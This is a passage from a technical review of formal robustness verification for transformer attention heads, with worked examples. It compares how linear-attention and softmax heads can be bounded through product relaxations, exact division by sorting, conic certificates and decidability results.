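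The Taylor and squared-product maps avoid this in the pairwise form, which has only the 64 products in the score and then one square. But the square adds its own error of up to $W^2/4$ when the score ranges over an interval of width $W$, and $W$ already includes the errors of all 64 products.

The bounds get looser with depth, because the planes depend on the ranges of their two factors and loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges in the next. For transformers with softmax attention that classify restaurant reviews, Shi and colleagues compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction. The certified radius was 48% of that distance for a one-layer model and 7% for a three-layer one. These percentages also reflect the looseness of the softmax bounds, and the true robust radius may be much smaller than the distance to the nearest word. Plain interval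 arithmetic did far worse, with radii of 0.0003 for one layer and 0.0000000007 for three.

### The small head with moves of 0.1

In the running example $q=(1,0)$, $k_1=(1,0.2)$ and $k_2=(0.2,1)$, and every coordinate may move by 0.1. The one undecided ReLU belongs to the second query coordinate, and its feature $b=\text{ReLU}(q_2)$ lies in $[0,0.1]$. The first feature is simply $q_1$, which lies in $[0.9,1.1]$. The weights are

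$$w_1=q_1k_{11}+b\,k_{12},\qquad w_2=q_1k_{21}+b\,k_{22}.$$

All the factors are non-negative, so the smallest weight comes from the smallest factors and the largest weight from the largest:

$$w_1\in[0.9\cdot0.9+0\cdot 0.1,\;\;1.1\cdot1.1+0.1\cdot0.3]=[0.81,\,1.24],$$
$$w_2\in[0.9\cdot0.1+0\cdot 0.9,\;\;1.1\cdot0.3+0.1\cdot1.1]=[0.09,\,0.44].$$

Each of the four limits of these weight intervals occurs for some input in the box, so neither interval can shrink. But the two weights can't reach their upper limits on the same input. The weight $w_1$ reaches 0.81 only when $q_1=0.9$ and $q_2\leq 0$, and then $w_2$ is at most 0.27, not 0.44.

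Softmax attention on this head uses nearly the same products. Its scores lie in $[0.78,1.24]$ and $[-0.02,0.44]$, so after the exponential each weight can vary by a factor of 1.58. The linear weight $w_2$ can vary by a factor of almost 5 because it is close to zero. Removing the exponential removes one relaxation but does not make the weights vary less.

The unnormalized output is $w_1-w_2$, since the values are 1 and −1. Subtracting the intervals gives a lower bound of $0.81-0.44=0.37$. The planes of Shi and colleagues do better because they remember that $q_1$ and $b$ occur in both weights. The lower planes for $w_1$ and the upper planes for $w_2$ combine to

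$$w_1-w_2\;\geq\;0.6\,q_1+0.9\,k_{11}-0.9\,k_{21}-b-0.54 .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $q_1=0.9$, $k_{11}=0.9$, $k_{21}=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, where it equals 0.44, the true minimum. The undecided ReLU adds no error here, because its upper line $q_2/2+0.05$ is exact at $q_2=0.1$, where the minimum occurs. The planes also give an exact upper bound of 1.10, compared with 1.15 from the intervals.

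Using the other lower plane and the other upper plane for every product drops the lower bound to 0.36, which is worse than the bound from plain intervals. So the choice of plane matters even in a head with four products.

### Choosing the planes

Liu and colleagues turned this choice into a familiar problem in May 2026. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the two lower planes. The larger of them is

$$\max(P_1,P_2)=P_1+\text{ReLU}(P_2-P_1).$$

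Verifiers can bound a ReLU from below by a line $\alpha t$ with any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting this line gives $(1-\alpha)P_1+\alpha P_2$, which is again a plane, so bound propagation can handle it. The same approach works for the upper planes, using $P_1-\text{ReLU}(P_1-P_2)$. Setting $\alpha=0$ everywhere gives the method of Shi and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of picking the slopes. The first is a rule of thumb from ReLU networks, which sets $\alpha$ to 1 if the input of the ReLU reaches further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. If the verifier takes the ranges of $x$ and $y$ as plain intervals, the input of this ReLU is $2r_xr_y(s+t)$, which always reaches exactly as far above zero as below, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either slope. The gains they measured with it presumably come from tighter ranges, for example ones computed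 from the linear bounds on query and key.

The second way treats all the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient descent until the verified margin is positive. Its results are much more convincing. On 1,400 tasks with sentiment classifiers of one to six layers, the two methods certified radii of up to 1.8 and 3.6 times the baseline's at six layers, but about the same as the baseline's at one layer on one of the two datasets. The optimization took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline, or about 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds for a six-layer model.

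In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached the same family of planes by mixing the two, without the ReLU. They also explain why the older choice looked optimal. Shi and colleagues had proved that their planes minimize the average error over the box, but the average error of a mixture is the same for every $\alpha$, so every mixture minimizes it. A proof depends on the error at the input where the margin is smallest, and there the planes can differ a lot, as 0.44 and 0.36 show.

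Huang and colleagues also derived the best convex quadratic lower bound on $xy$ and used its tangent planes as a second family of bounds. The table gives each bound's errors as fractions of the product of the two widths.

| Bound on one side of $xy$ | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two planes | 1 | 1/4 |
| Halfway between the two planes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Best quadratic | 1/4 | 1/6 |
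| Both planes together | 1/4 | 1/12 |

In their tests, the mixed planes beat the tangent planes, and the gains over the baseline were modest. For three-layer models, the average certified radius rose by 9% on restaurant reviews and 3% on film reviews. The factor of 3.6 that Liu and colleagues report is a best case on a deeper model, so the two results are compatible.

Optimizing the slopes can't give a tighter bound than the envelope. In the $x(1-x)$ example, an equal mixture of the two upper planes gives the constant 0.5, which is the same bound the two planes give together, and no other slope gives a tighter one. To tighten the bound from 0.5 to 0.25, a verifier has to use the fact that the two factors come from the same token.

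### Keeping the factors together

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, does this by giving each product a variable of its own. For the small example, let $Y$ stand for $x^2$ and put the variables into a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\x&Y\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $Y=x^2$, this matrix has no negative eigenvalue. That condition is equivalent to $Y\geq x^2$ and is convex, so a solver can impose it. The product $x(1-x)$ becomes $x-Y$, which is linear in the matrix entries and can't exceed $x-x^2\leq 0.25$. This bound is exact without any splitting.

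Ataei's certificate, published in November 2026, applies the same idea to the output of a whole softmax head along one direction. The matrix holds the changes in all the tokens, all the attention weights, and an entry for every product of two of them, so the scores and output are linear in its entries. For the softmax, an exponential cone, a constraint that modern solvers support, enforces exactly the condition that each weight is at least the exponential it should equal. The upper bound is only a straight line between the ends of the weight's range.

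A small constraint on the matrix entry for $a^2$ turned out to be essential. Each weight $a$ lies between known limits, so $(a-a^{\text{lo}})(a^{\text{hi}}-a)\geq 0$, which limits that entry. With this constraint, the error on synthetic heads shrank with the square of the perturbation radius. After Ataei replaced it with a weaker one, the error shrank only a little faster than the radius, so it stayed a sizeable fraction of the output's movement however small the perturbation.

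Numerical solvers can also return invalid upper bounds. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, the solver's bound was lower than a value that some input attained. Ataei therefore uses the solver's dual solution to compute a corrected bound, which is valid even if the solver stops early.

The main test used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Each token vector a head reads could move within a ball whose radius was 0.1% to 1% of the vector's length. A second set of runs held the query fixed and let only the other tokens move, by 0.2% to 2%. The baselines were CROWN, a standard method of linear bound propagation, and the version of CROWN that optimizes slopes. The table gives the median error as a fraction of how far the output can actually move.

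| Query | Radius | CROWN | CROWN, optimized | Ataei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| fixed | 1% | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| moving | 0.2% | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| moving | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The certificate was tighter on all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of four to twenty. When the query moved by 1%, CROWN's error was twice the output's range, which makes its bound nearly useless, while the certificate's error was a tenth of that range.

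The certificate is much slower than CROWN, which takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case. When the query moves, the certificate takes a median of 22 seconds if the head attends to five tokens and 382 seconds if it attends to 13. All of these results are for a single head, and the method doesn't yet extend through several layers.

Comparing fixed and moving queries suggests that some of CROWN's looseness comes from bounding the products of queries and keys. With a fixed query, each score is linear in its key, so the only bilinear terms left are the products of weights and values. Letting the query move as well multiplied CROWN's error at a radius of 1% by 19 and the certificate's by only 4.5. The products can't explain the whole increase, because the scores also vary about 2.4 times as widely when the query moves. But that wider range affects both methods, and the certificate's error grew much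 less.

### Why separate relaxations add up

Ataei also proves a limit for any method that relaxes one operation at a time. For products, the argument is short. Any plane that lies above $xy$ on a box lies above it at two opposite corners, $(l_x,l_y)$ and $(u_x,u_y)$. At the centre, the plane is the average of its values at these corners, so it exceeds the product there by at least $r_xr_y$, whatever its slopes. The unperturbed input sits at the centre of every box at the same time. At that input, the bound for a sum of products therefore pays $r_xr_y$ for every term at once:

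$$\text{excess}\;\geq\;\sum_o |c_o|\,r_{x,o}\,r_{y,o},$$

where $c_o$ is the coefficient of product $o$ in the output.

Adding up separate bounds on each coordinate's product can give a loose bound on the inner product, depending on how the query and key can change. Suppose their changes are 64-dimensional vectors, each of length at most $\rho$. The inner product of these changes is at most $\rho^2$, but any single coordinate can reach $\rho$, so the separate bounds add up to $64\rho^2$. If each coordinate could instead vary independently between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, all 64 products could reach $\rho^2$ at once, and $64\rho^2$ would be tight.

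This is also why the planes are exact on the small head, whose six coordinates vary independently. In a trained head, even if the input set is a box, the 64 coordinates of a key can't all reach their extremes at once.

The theorem covers the second-order part of a function, which is what remains after subtracting its tangent at the unperturbed input. A head's output also has a linear part, which bound propagation handles well, so Ataei offers the theorem only as an interpretation of the results on single heads.

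Ataei measured how much the second-order part of one GPT-2 layer can shift the output of a head in the next layer when one token changes at the first layer's input. Across 132 cases, the sum of separate maxima exceeded the true maximum by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii, CROWN's bound was between 1.26 and 2.34 times this sum, so taking the maxima separately accounts for most of its looseness.

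With softmax counted as one operation, the activation functions of the feedforward network and the products of attention weights and values made up 79% to 92% of the sum. Linear attention replaces softmax but keeps both of these operations.

### What carries over to linear attention

Everything about products applies unchanged, including the envelope, the mixed planes with optimized slopes, the theorem on separate maxima, and Ataei's matrix of products. The exponential cone and the straight line above the exponential are no longer needed. In Ataei's proof, that line contributes one of the three terms in the bound on the certificate's error. The other two come from products, one from the query and key changing together and the other from a weight changing together with its own value.

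Tighter softmax bounds also become unnecessary. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proved that its curved bounds on softmax are always at least as tight as the linear ones that transformer verifiers had used until then. The upper bounds improved considerably in numerical tests, so the old relaxation was quite loose.

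Liu and colleagues tested these softmax bounds and their own optimized planes on the same shallow, three-layer model at a fixed radius. The softmax bounds raised the verified margin by only 1.18%, the optimized planes by 0.46%, and both together by 1.61%. This small test is the only direct comparison of the two repairs here, and it counts against Liu and colleagues' view that dot products are the main difficulty. It doesn't settle the matter, because it measures how much margin each repair recovers, not how much each operation loses.

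Ataei attributes the difficulty to the product of a moving query with the keys, and supports this with a hardness proof and the GPT-2 results. If that is right, a head with linear attention and a moving query is still hard to bound tightly, and the low-compute linear methods will still give loose bounds for it.

ReLU features suit the matrix of products because $z=\text{ReLU}(t)$ is equivalent to $z\geq 0$, $z\geq t$ and $z^2=zt$, which are all linear in the matrix entries. A certificate for linear attention could therefore drop the exponential cone without replacing it with another approximation of a curve. However, Ataei's tests cover only softmax heads, and the matrix for linear attention would need a row for every feature of every key. With 13 tokens, the key features alone would need 832 rows at 64 features per key, or 3,328 if the map were widened to 256 features for recall.

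## Bounding the division by the normalizer

After computing the products, the small head divides. Its weights lie in $[0.81,1.24]$ and $[0.09,0.44]$, its values are 1 and −1, and its output is $(w_1-w_2)/(w_1+w_2)$. The numerator lies in $[0.37,1.15]$ and the normalizer in $[0.90,1.68]$. A verifier that divides the first interval by the second gets a lower bound of $0.37/1.68=0.220$ and an upper bound of $1.15/0.90=1.278$.

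The upper bound of 1.278 is sound but unattainable, because a weighted average of 1 and −1 can't exceed 1 if no weight is negative. Reaching 1.278 would require $w_1$ to be 1.24 in the numerator and 0.81 in the denominator at the same time.

### Softmax leaves the same division

Take a softmax head with fixed values, whose scores $s_j$ may vary independently within intervals $[\ell_j,u_j]$. The exponential is increasing, so as $s_j$ runs through its interval, the unnormalized weight $w_j=e^{s_j}$ runs through $[e^{\ell_j},e^{u_j}]$. The worst case of the head is

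$$\min_{L_j\leq w_j\leq U_j}\;\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad L_j=e^{\ell_j},\quad U_j=e^{u_j}.$$

For a normalized linear head with fixed values and independent weight intervals, the worst case is the same expression as for softmax, except that $L_j$ and $U_j$ are derived differently. Removing the exponential changes the box of weights but leaves the division equally hard to bound.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi solve this problem exactly for softmax, with a method called Vertex-Softmax. Their proof begins by substituting $y=e^s$ and never uses the exponential again, so it also covers linear attention. Linear weights can be zero, unlike softmax weights, but the proof requires only that the normalizer be positive throughout the box.

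### Sorting the values

Let $\rho$ be the smallest output that any weights in the box produce. No output is below $\rho$, and multiplying by the positive normalizer gives

$$\sum_j (v_j-\rho)\,w_j\;\geq\;0\quad\text{for all weights in the box,}$$

with equality at the worst case. The worst-case weights therefore minimize this sum. Each weight appears in one term only, so each can be chosen separately: the upper limit $U_j$ if $v_j<\rho$, and the lower limit $L_j$ if $v_j>\rho$. In words, the minimum gives as much weight as possible to the values below it and as little as possible to those above.

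The solver doesn't know $\rho$ in advance, but once it sorts the values, the switch from upper to lower limits can happen in only $K+1$ places for $K$ tokens. It computes the output for each place and takes the smallest. Running sums make this fast, so sorting takes most of the computing time. Checking every corner of the box would take $2^K$ evaluations.

In the small head, the sorted values are −1 and 1, and there are three candidates:

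- both weights at their lower limits: $0.72/0.90=0.800$;
- $w_2$ at its upper limit and $w_1$ at its lower: $0.37/1.25=0.296$;
- both at their upper limits: $0.80/1.68=0.476$.

The minimum is 0.296, and the mirrored calculation gives a maximum of 0.865. The table also includes the same calculations for softmax, again without dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Method | ReLU features | Softmax |
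|---|---|---|
| Dividing the two intervals | [0.220, 1.278] | [0.126, 0.783] |
| Sorting | [0.296, 0.865] | [0.168, 0.558] |
| True range | [0.367, 0.833] | [0.217, 0.537] |

In both columns, the sorted bounds are about 1.22 times as wide as the true range. This is not evidence about trained heads, because the example has only two keys, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic, and other numbers could have given a different result.

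Karnik and Mendel had already used the same switch point in 2001 to average numbers with uncertain weights in fuzzy logic. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) describes their method. Verifiers for transformers used a different method. Shi and colleagues bound a quotient $x/y$ by first bounding $1/y$ and then the product of $x$ and $1/y$, which treats the two as separate quantities.

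The looseness of each bound can be compared on three tokens with values 2, 1 and 0 and weights in $[1,2]$. Dividing the numerator's interval by the denominator's gives an upper bound of $6/3=2$. A tighter method first bounds each token's share of the total weight. A token's share is smallest when its own weight is at its lower limit and all others are at their upper limits, as in the formula that Wei and colleagues give for softmax, and largest in the opposite case. Each share therefore lies between $1/5$ and $2/4$, which lowers the upper bound to $2\cdot0.5+1\cdot0.5=1.5$. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 lowers it to 1.3, and sorting the tokens by value gives the exact maximum, 1.25. Wei and colleagues list the sum-to-one condition among their constraints and note that Shi and colleagues did not use it.

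In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the looseness in transformer verification to relaxing softmax's exponential, sum and reciprocal one at a time. They relaxed softmax as a single function of all its inputs and certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues in similar running times.

### What the exact division gains in a verifier

To use the sorted solution in a whole network, Rezazadeh and Davoodi propagate bounds backward from the margin to the attention layer. This bounds the margin below by a constant plus one weighted average for each head and query. The verifier replaces each varying value with its lower limit, which is sound because no weight is negative, and minimizes each average by sorting. For full blocks, it also runs ordinary bound propagation and keeps the better of the two results.

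They tested small image classifiers that split each image into patches and treat the patches as tokens:

| Task | Change allowed per pixel | Certified, plain bound propagation | Certified, with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing, with feedforward layer | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

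The first three rows count only images that the network classified correctly. The last row counts all images, of which the network classified 70.8% correctly, so even the better method left most correct answers unproved.

Bound propagation with optimized slopes is a stronger competitor to sorting. On one multi-head block with a shortcut connection, it certified 41.0% of the images at a change of 0.03, compared with 33.7% for sorting. At 0.05, sorting did better, certifying 16.3% compared with 6.7% for the optimized slopes.

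In a timed run with a feedforward layer, sorting took about 0.0002 seconds per image, while computing the intervals and value bounds it needs took about a second. Plain bound propagation took a tenth of a second.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that the sorted solution is the tightest bound computable from the intervals alone. Any tighter bound must use information that the intervals leave out. On tiny examples with a single query, they attributed 0.157 of the remaining error of 0.205 to bounding the values separately from the weights, and 0.048 to treating the scores as independent.

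Ataei gives an example of the first kind of error. One key has score $t/2$ and value $-2t$, where $t$ lies between −½ and ½. The other key has score 0 and value −1. As the first key's score rises, its value falls, and the true maximum of the output is −0.124, at $t=-½$. The intervals allow the first key's highest score and highest value together, so sorting returns +0.124. A head with linear weights can have the same kind of dependence.

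This error shrinks slowly as the box gets smaller. On the GPT-2 heads with a fixed query, Ataei tested a somewhat looser variant of the sorted bound, which also separates weights from values. As the radius grew from 0.2% to 2%, its median error rose from 17% to 22% of the output's range, while CROWN's rose from 2% to 26%. Exact division is worth using when the input box is large, which agrees with the image results.

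### Clearing the denominator

Often the verifier doesn't need the whole output range, only a proof that the output stays above some threshold $\lambda$. If the normalizer is positive, it can multiply through:

$$\frac{\sum_j w_jv_j}{\sum_j w_j}\geq\lambda\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\sum_j (v_j-\lambda)\,w_j\geq 0 .$$

The right-hand side contains no division, and with ReLU features and fixed values, its only nonlinear operations are ReLUs and products of query and key features. The verifier can therefore propagate it back to the input using the planes from the previous section, instead of stopping at the weight intervals.

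In the small head, the condition for $\lambda=0.3$ is $0.7w_1-1.3w_2\geq0$. The weight intervals give a lower bound of $0.7\cdot0.81-1.3\cdot0.44=-0.005$, so the proof fails. The planes of Shi and colleagues account for the two weights sharing a query. They give a lower bound of $0.44-1.2\lambda$, attained at $w_1=0.82$ and $w_2=0.38$. This is 0.08 for $\lambda=0.3$, so the proof succeeds. It also succeeds for every threshold up to $0.44/1.2=0.367$, the true minimum of the head's output. The same method gives the true maximum, 0.833.

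Linear attention does simplify this step of the proof. With softmax, multiplying through by the normalizer still leaves one exponential per key, and each needs a relaxation. Two keys are a special case, because the output depends only on the difference of their scores. A verifier can bound that difference directly and, with the right planes, also get the true range.

The simplification helps less if the values also vary, because each term then becomes a product of three varying quantities. It also requires a threshold for one particular combination of output coordinates. In the middle of a network, though, later layers use the output in many combinations, and the verifier needs linear bounds on it rather than a yes-or-no answer.

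### Exact answers for a fixed query

Suppose only other tokens vary and the query stays fixed. If the tokens vary independently, each term of the cleared sum depends on a single token, and the verifier can maximize the terms one by one. For the largest output of the head, define

$$H(\lambda)=\sum_j \max_{x_j}\; w_j(x_j)\,\big(v_j(x_j)-\lambda\big).$$

If $H(\lambda)$ is positive, some input gives an output above $\lambda$, and if it is negative, none does. $H$ decreases as $\lambda$ grows and is zero only at the true maximum. Ataei proves this for softmax and finds the zero with Dinkelbach's 1967 method for maximizing ratios. The method starts with the output of any input as $\lambda$, finds the tokens that maximize the terms, takes their output as the new $\lambda$, and repeats.

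In the small head with $q$ fixed at $(1,0)$, the weights are the first coordinates of the keys, in $[0.9,1.1]$ and $[0.1,0.3]$. Then

$$H(\lambda)=1.1\,(1-\lambda)-0.1\,(1+\lambda)=1-1.2\lambda .$$

The search starts at the unperturbed output of 0.667, where $H$ is 0.2. The maximizing weights, 1.1 and 0.1, give an output of $1/1.2=0.833$, where $H$ is zero, so the search stops after one step.

For softmax, maximizing a single term is easy. The term depends on its token only through a score and a value, both linear in the token, so an input box maps to a polygon in the score-value plane, and the maximum lies on the polygon's edge. Ataei computed exact worst cases for the GPT-2 heads in 17,280 combinations of head, prompt, query position and radius, taking a median of 0.13 seconds each. When the query also varies, the problem becomes NP-hard.

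The splitting into terms works equally well for linear weights, as long as the normalizer stays positive. The individual terms are where ReLU features cause trouble. With fixed query features $a_m\geq0$, the weight of a key computed from token $x$ is

$$w(x)=\sum_m a_m\,\text{ReLU}(g_m\cdot x),$$

where $g_m$ is the $m$-th row of the key matrix. If the matrix contains both $g_m$ and $-g_m$, and the query features are all 1, each pair adds up to $|g_m\cdot x|$. The largest value of $\sum_m|g_m\cdot x|$ over a box is NP-hard to compute in general, and Ataei's hardness proof for moving queries rests on the same quantity. Add a second, fixed key with weight 1 and value 0, and give the varying key the value 1. The output is then $w/(w+1)$, which is largest exactly when $w$ is.

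With a fixed query and only one varying key, the problem is already NP-hard for a ReLU head but has a fast exact solution for softmax attention, so removing the exponential makes it harder.

The boxes that arise in practice may still be manageable. If a key has ten undecided ReLUs, its term has at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ pieces, and the weight is linear on each. Each key's term can be handled separately, so 100 such keys have at most about 100,000 pieces in total, not $2^{1000}$.

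The second-order Taylor map avoids the problem. Its weight $1+s+s^2/2$ depends on the token only through the score $s$, as in softmax, so the polygon argument still applies. On each edge of the polygon, the term is a cubic polynomial, and solving a quadratic equation gives its maximum. This map is a better choice than ReLU for exact answers with fixed queries.

### Why the method stops after one layer

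Ataei's theorem covers one head, and both of its assumptions fail after the first layer. In the second layer, the query is computed from the previous layer's output, so it varies whenever any token it attended to in the first layer varies. The keys no longer vary independently either, because each already mixes several input tokens.

Clearing the denominators also becomes unwieldy. After a first layer with one head, token $j$ is a vector divided by its own normalizer $D_j$. A positive denominator factors out of a ReLU, since $\text{ReLU}(P/D)=\text{ReLU}(P)/D$. The second-layer weight between tokens $i$ and $j$ is therefore a numerator over $D_iD_j$, and multiplying it by the value of token $j$ puts another $D_j$ in the denominator. The factor $D_i$ is common to all terms and cancels, but every token $j$ has its own $D_j^2$. With 13 tokens, clearing them all multiplies each term by the squares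 of the other 12 normalizers. More heads and layers add more factors.

A verifier can instead leave each first-layer output as a variable $o$ with the condition $oD=N$, where $N$ is the numerator and $D$ is the normalizer. This keeps the products short, but it loses the separation that made the single head easy to verify.

### Normalizers near zero

The analysis so far assumes a positive normalizer. The theorem in *Chimera* (2026) on how closely linear attention approximates softmax also requires every normalizer to stay above some $\gamma>0$. A verifier has to prove such a lower bound for each input box, which it sometimes can't do with ReLU features.

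If the small head's query is $(0.05,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$, the output is still 0.667, because the length of the query cancels with ReLU features, as *Norm×Direction* (2025) shows in general. But a move of up to 0.1 per coordinate is now large compared with the query, and lets the first coordinate range from −0.05 to 0.15 and the second from −0.1 to 0.1. If neither is positive, both features are zero, and the head computes $0/0$. Where the output is defined, it ranges from −0.833 to 0.833. The softmax output for the same query stays between −0.075 and 0.124.

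The unbounded gradient that Qin and colleagues blamed for unstable training is thus also a problem for verification. A network whose query vectors have large norms is easier to verify, but nothing in the attention formula favors large norms.

Adding a small constant to the features prevents the $0/0$ but doesn't make the output stable. With $\text{ReLU}(x)+0.01$, the two weights lie in $[0.010,0.212]$ and $[0.010,0.172]$. Sorting gives the output range $[-0.89,0.91]$, which is nearly the full range possible for a weighted average of 1 and −1. Dividing the numerator's interval by the denominator's gives about $[-7.9,9.9]$.

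Programs also often add a small constant $\eta$ to the normalizer. This is equivalent to adding a token with weight $\eta$ and value 0, so the sorted solution still applies with that token included. The proof has to use the same $\eta$ as the program, because $\eta$ determines the output when the original normalizer is near zero.

With the Taylor map, the division is safe because each weight is at least ½, but a verifier that bounds $s$ and $s^2$ separately can lose this guarantee. For scores in $[-3,1]$, separate bounds give $1-3+0=-2$ as the lower limit of the weight. Writing the weight as $\tfrac12(s+1)^2+\tfrac12$ gives the exact interval, $[0.5,2.5]$.

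A much simpler bound is available when one key dominates. If that key's weight is at least $r$ times the total weight of all the others, the output lies within $1/(1+r)$ of the key's value, measured as a fraction of the largest distance from that value to another. Troxell and colleagues use a condition of this kind to build linear-attention networks with known robustness for testing verifiers. Trained heads may rarely satisfy it. In the example with 100 random keys, the interference that weakens recall with ReLU features also leaves the right key with only 3.1% of the weight, so $r$ is 0.03 and the bound is almost useless. With softmax, the right key has 99.3% of the weight, so $r$ is about 140 and the output stays within 0.7%.

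### What dropping the normalizer costs

Unnormalized linear attention avoids the division, which makes the proof easier for a single head. In the small head, the planes already gave the exact range of $w_1-w_2$, from 0.44 to 1.10.

But 1.10 is greater than either value, because the output is no longer an average without the normalizer. With 100 tokens, weights up to 1.24 and values up to 1, the output can reach 124, whereas a normalized head's output never exceeds 1, however loose the verifier's weight intervals are. The layer after an unnormalized head therefore starts from wider input ranges.

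Most designs divide again soon afterwards, usually with RMSNorm, and this division is harder to bound. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes a form of RMSNorm that also rescales each coordinate by a learned factor.

To see this on the small head, let the values be the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the unnormalized output is $(w_1,w_2)$. Leaving out the small constant and the learned factor, the first coordinate after RMSNorm is

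$$\frac{w_1}{\sqrt{(w_1^2+w_2^2)/2}} .$$

Over the weight intervals, the quotient ranges from 1.243 to 1.411. Dividing the numerator's interval by the denominator's gives $[0.871,2.152]$, which is nearly eight times as wide. Sorting doesn't help, because the denominator is no longer a plain sum of weights, and multiplying through by it leaves a square root that couples all the tokens.

RMSNorm can also get closer to dividing by zero than the normalizer can, because an unnormalized output sums values of both signs, which can cancel, while the normalizer sums only non-negative weights. If the small constant under the root is $10^{-6}$, RMSNorm multiplies an output near zero, and any looseness in the verifier's bounds on it, by up to 1,000.

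This second division may also be removable. Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalization in their softmax classifiers, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same. Zhang, Shen and colleagues did the same. However, those models were small, and their attention still computed averages. For gated linear attention, *ReGLA* (2025) tested whether the extra normalization layer is still necessary when the feature map already bounds the inner products. Its experiments suggest that the layer helps training in ways other than limiting gradients. For a network meant to be formally verified, keeping the original normalizer and training it to stay well above zero seems safer.

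## Exact verification without the exponential

A head with ReLU features uses only additions, products, divisions and comparisons. A verifier can therefore write the whole problem as a statement about real numbers, without relaxing anything. Suppose the question is whether any input in the small head's box gives an output below 0.3. It amounts to asking whether there are numbers $q_1,q_2,k_{11},k_{12},k_{21},k_{22}$ in their intervals, and further numbers $b$ and $o$, with

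$$(q_2>0\ \text{and}\ b=q_2)\ \text{or}\ (q_2\leq 0\ \text{and}\ b=0),$$
$$o\,(w_1+w_2)=w_1-w_2,\qquad o<0.3,$$

where $w_1=q_1k_{11}+b\,k_{12}$ and $w_2=q_1k_{21}+b\,k_{22}$ are the two weights. The true minimum of the output is 0.367, so no such numbers exist. If the normalizer could be zero, any $o$ would satisfy the equation for that input, and the statement would come out true. The formula therefore flags a possible $0/0$ as a violation.

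Tarski's decision procedure eliminates the variables one at a time. For example, "some real $x$ satisfies $x^2+bx+c=0$" is equivalent to $b^2-4c\geq 0$, which does not contain $x$. Once all the variables are eliminated, only comparisons between constants remain, and each is true or false.

The formula has a fixed list of variables, so it covers inputs of one length, and a verifier needs one formula for each length up to the maximum. Without a maximum, this approach can't guarantee anything about inputs of every length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that no algorithm can always decide whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input, for the encoders that theorists usually consider.

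### Which layers stay within real arithmetic

The table sorts the parts of a network by whether a formula in real arithmetic can describe them.

| Part of the network | How a formula expresses it | Does a decision algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, gates clipped at 0 and 1 | separate linear cases | yes |
| Identity, ReLU, Taylor and squared-product features | products and linear cases | yes |
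| Division by the normalizer | $oD=N$ | yes |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | $r>0$, $\;r^2=\text{mean square}+\epsilon$, $\;r\,o=x$ | yes |
| Softmax, ELU+1, Performer, Hedgehog, sigmoid, SiLU | exponential | yes, if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Exact GELU | integral of an exponential | the theorem for exponentials does not cover it |

LayerNorm takes a square root, which a formula can describe by its square. Ataei gives the GPT-2 version, which first subtracts the vector's mean and afterwards applies a learned scale and shift. Both steps are linear. GELU, the usual activation in GPT-style feedforward layers, multiplies its input by the normal distribution function. Many programs use an approximation built from the hyperbolic tangent, and that approximation belongs in the same row as softmax.

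The general procedure for deciding such formulas takes doubly exponential time, but it also handles arbitrary nesting of "for all" and "there exists". Verification only requires deciding whether a counterexample exists, and John Canny showed in 1988 that polynomial memory is enough for this. The known algorithms still take exponential time in the number of variables. The small head has eight variables, while one query and 100 keys, each with 64 coordinates, have 6,464, not counting values or features.

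### How much the exponential loses

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to Tarski's open problem about the reals with an exponential function. An algorithm for either would give an algorithm for the other.

Their theorem does not mention attention, but softmax attention can express the same things. Suppose a head compares a score $s$ with a score of 0, so that the first weight is $p=e^s/(e^s+1)$. If the values are $y$ and 0, the output is $py$. The equation $py=y-p$ is linear in the outputs and the input, and it holds only if $y=e^s$. Attention can also express products, because two such heads with scores $xy$ and $z$ have equal weights only if $z=xy$. An exact verifier for softmax attention with unbounded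 inputs would therefore solve Tarski's problem.

Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the theory with the exponential is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, reached the same result by a different route, again assuming the conjecture. It says that if no non-trivial combination of the complex numbers $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with rational coefficients is zero, then at least $n$ of the numbers

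$$z_1,\dots,z_n,\;e^{z_1},\dots,e^{z_n}$$

are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients links them. For $z_1=1$ and $z_2=\pi i$, it implies that no such equation links $e$ and $\pi$. A decision procedure needs this kind of guarantee because it has to know whether two expressions are exactly equal, and computing more digits can never confirm that. In November 2026 D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still used the conjecture as an unproved assumption.

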